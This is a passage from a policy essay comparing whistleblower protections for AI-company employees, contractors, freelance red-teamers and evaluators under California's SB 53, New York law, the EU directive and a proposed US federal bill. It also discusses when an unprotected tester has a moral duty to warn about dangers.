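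Contractors get none of these protections. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, and an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, later told the Public Press he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

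The change matters because frontier companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluation. A contractor who works full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they are legally an employee, but a freelance red-teamer with several clients is unlikely to. Outside evaluation firms have no protection under SB 53 either, even if they are only answering questions in a government investigation.

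New York's general whistleblower law is broader, covering contractors as well as employees and letting them report a substantial and specific danger without showing that it threatens 50 people. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

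### Europe's directive and the federal bill

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learn about a breach of EU law through their work. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, trainees and former workers, as well as people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place. Since August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act.

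A volunteer in this sense is someone who works for an organisation without pay. A person who joins a developer's official testing programme might qualify, but a hobbyist who attacks a public model at home probably wouldn't, because they have no working relationship with the developer. The directive also covers only breaches of the law, not dangers in general. That limit matters less in Europe than it would in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger that a developer has ignored will often be a breach.

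The main U.S. proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal an advanced system, or any failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't require that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths.

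Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. A successful whistleblower would get the job back with twice the lost pay, plus compensation and legal costs. If a developer dropped a freelance red-teamer who earned $4,000 a month from it, and the red-teamer won after six months, the lost pay would be $24,000 and the red-teamer would receive $48,000 with interest, before any other compensation. Companies couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

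The bill would probably have helped people in Kokotajlo's position too. It prohibits retaliation in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, so a company that cancelled a former employee's equity because of a protected report would be taking a serious legal risk. But it protects only reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, so it would not help an employee who went to a newspaper, even as a last resort. SB 53 has the same limit. Europe's directive protects public warnings in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

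The federal bill also leaves out unpaid volunteers, because it defines an employer as someone who compensates a person for work. A contest winner could argue that a prize is compensation, though it would be strange to protect the winner but not the 300 people who lost.

The bill would stop an evaluation firm like Irregular from firing an engineer who reported a danger in a customer's model. It might not stop the customer from taking its business elsewhere, because the bill protects individuals and the customer doesn't pay the engineer. A firm that depends on a few developers would therefore still have a strong reason to discourage its staff from reporting them.

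| Person | California, including SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for safety risks | Yes, for catastrophic dangers and violations of law | Yes, for breaches of EU law | Yes, for serious dangers and violations of federal law |
| Other employee | For violations of law only | Yes, for breaches | Yes |
| Freelance red-teamer | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes, for breaches | Yes |
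| Employee of an evaluation firm | Against the firm, for violations of law, but not against the developer | Yes, for breaches | Against the firm, but less clearly against the developer |
| Volunteer in a developer's programme | No | Probably, for breaches | No, though a prize might count as pay |
| Former employee reporting after leaving | Doubtful | Yes, for breaches they learned of at work | Yes |
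| Uninvited researcher | No | Probably not | No |

The federal bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The whistleblower bill and the amendment, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

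The June draft of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have protected whistleblowers who were contractors or former employees as well as employees, but the FRONTIER Act itself dropped the whistleblower protections. In Utah, a bill that would have let whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

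The FRONTIER Act could weaken California's protection. As introduced, it would override state rules on risk transparency, incident reporting and audits. If SB 53's duties disappeared, most California employees would have fewer violations to report. Trahan's November revision would avoid this.

### The case for protecting fewer people

Developers have two serious objections to broad protection. The first is that anyone with protection might reveal a trade secret and then claim to have been blowing the whistle. The second is that most people at a large company don't know enough to judge whether a model is dangerous, so protecting all of them would produce many false alarms. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that if too many people have protection, the number who might use it unfairly "goes really high". LawAI also sees some merit in the narrow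 rule, because the people responsible for safety are likely to make the best-informed reports.

The argument about secrets supports limiting where people can take their concerns more than limiting who can raise them, since a report to the Attorney General is very different from a post on social media. SB 53 already exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law, and officials who pass them on must consider the risk to trade secrets. A 2016 federal law also protects anyone, including contractors, who reveals a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. The safety staff whom SB 53 does protect often know far more valuable secrets than a freelancer who has spent two weeks attacking one model.

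False alarms are a better reason for caution. Suppose a developer's safety staff make 12 reports a year, and four reveal a real danger. If the law also protected several thousand contractors and other employees, they might make another 100 reports, of which five reveal a real danger. The other 95 would be false alarms. If an official needed three days to dismiss each one, they would take 285 working days, or a little more than a year's work for one person. Finding five real dangers would easily justify that work, but it would not justify dealing with 10,000 false alarms or delaying a release for each one.

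Experience in other industries suggests that the number of reports would be manageable. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors who report safety hazards, and those industries also have trade secrets and nervous employees. Europe's directive instead requires reasonable grounds for a report and makes member states punish people who knowingly report false information, whatever their job. This seems better than California's reliance on job titles, which are a poor guide to whether somebody is telling the truth.

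However, protecting people who report dangers doesn't help much if nobody can act on their reports. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If a state protected thousands more people but hired nobody who could assess a virology test, it would get more reports but might not prevent more harm.

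### A duty to warn without protection

If a freelance red-teamer has watched a model give correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the developer has ignored a report about it, most people would think that the red-teamer ought to tell somebody. They would think less of one who kept quiet to protect a contract. This duty may seem unfair when no law stops the developer from dropping the red-teamer for speaking up, but the lack of a law doesn't make the danger smaller, and losing a client is much less serious than dozens of deaths.

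Without legal protection, the evidence must be stronger and the danger greater before silence becomes wrong. A protected employee should probably report even a modest suspicion, because reporting carries little risk. An unprotected freelancer with the same suspicion could lose half a year's income over something that turns out to be nothing. The freelancer should still mention it to the developer, as part of doing the job honestly, but can reasonably wait for better evidence before going to the authorities.

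Someone without protection can also reduce the risk of giving a warning by reporting confidentially to the EU's AI Office or New York's Attorney General. If only three people ran the test, though, the developer can guess who sent even an anonymous report. Leaving out the details may help. A message advising officials to ask whether the developer has tested photographs reveals no jailbreak or trade secret, and any of a dozen people could have sent it. A retired expert who no longer needs work from the developer has less to lose than the freelancer, though an old confidentiality agreement may still apply.

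Signing an agreement can also make it harder to give a warning later. If Kokotajlo had accepted the non-disparagement agreement and then discovered something terrible, the money at stake would have made it much harder to speak. Few people would say that he had a duty to risk nearly $2 million for a warning he might never need to give. But someone who knowingly sells a promise of silence about safety has a weaker excuse for staying quiet later than someone who never had a choice. Many contractors have little choice, because a developer that hires hundreds of them is unlikely to renegotiate its standard terms for one.

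A legal duty to warn would need more justification than a moral one. A person deciding whether to speak can weigh the evidence of danger against personal circumstances, such as a sick child or an unpaid mortgage, but a statute applies to everyone who meets its definition, whatever their circumstances. It would be unfair for a state to fine a contractor for staying silent while allowing the developer to punish them for speaking. A legislature that wants to require warnings from outsiders should therefore protect them in the same law. California avoids that unfairness because it doesn't require contractors to warn, but it has made contractors who see a danger more likely to say nothing.

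Developers can address this without waiting for legislators. A developer could add a clause to every freelance contract and to the rules of every bounty, promising not to end the work, withhold a prize or sue because someone reports a danger to a regulator in good faith. The clause would be very little burden to an honest company. Without it, a developer can't assume that its outside testers have found no danger just because none has reported one.
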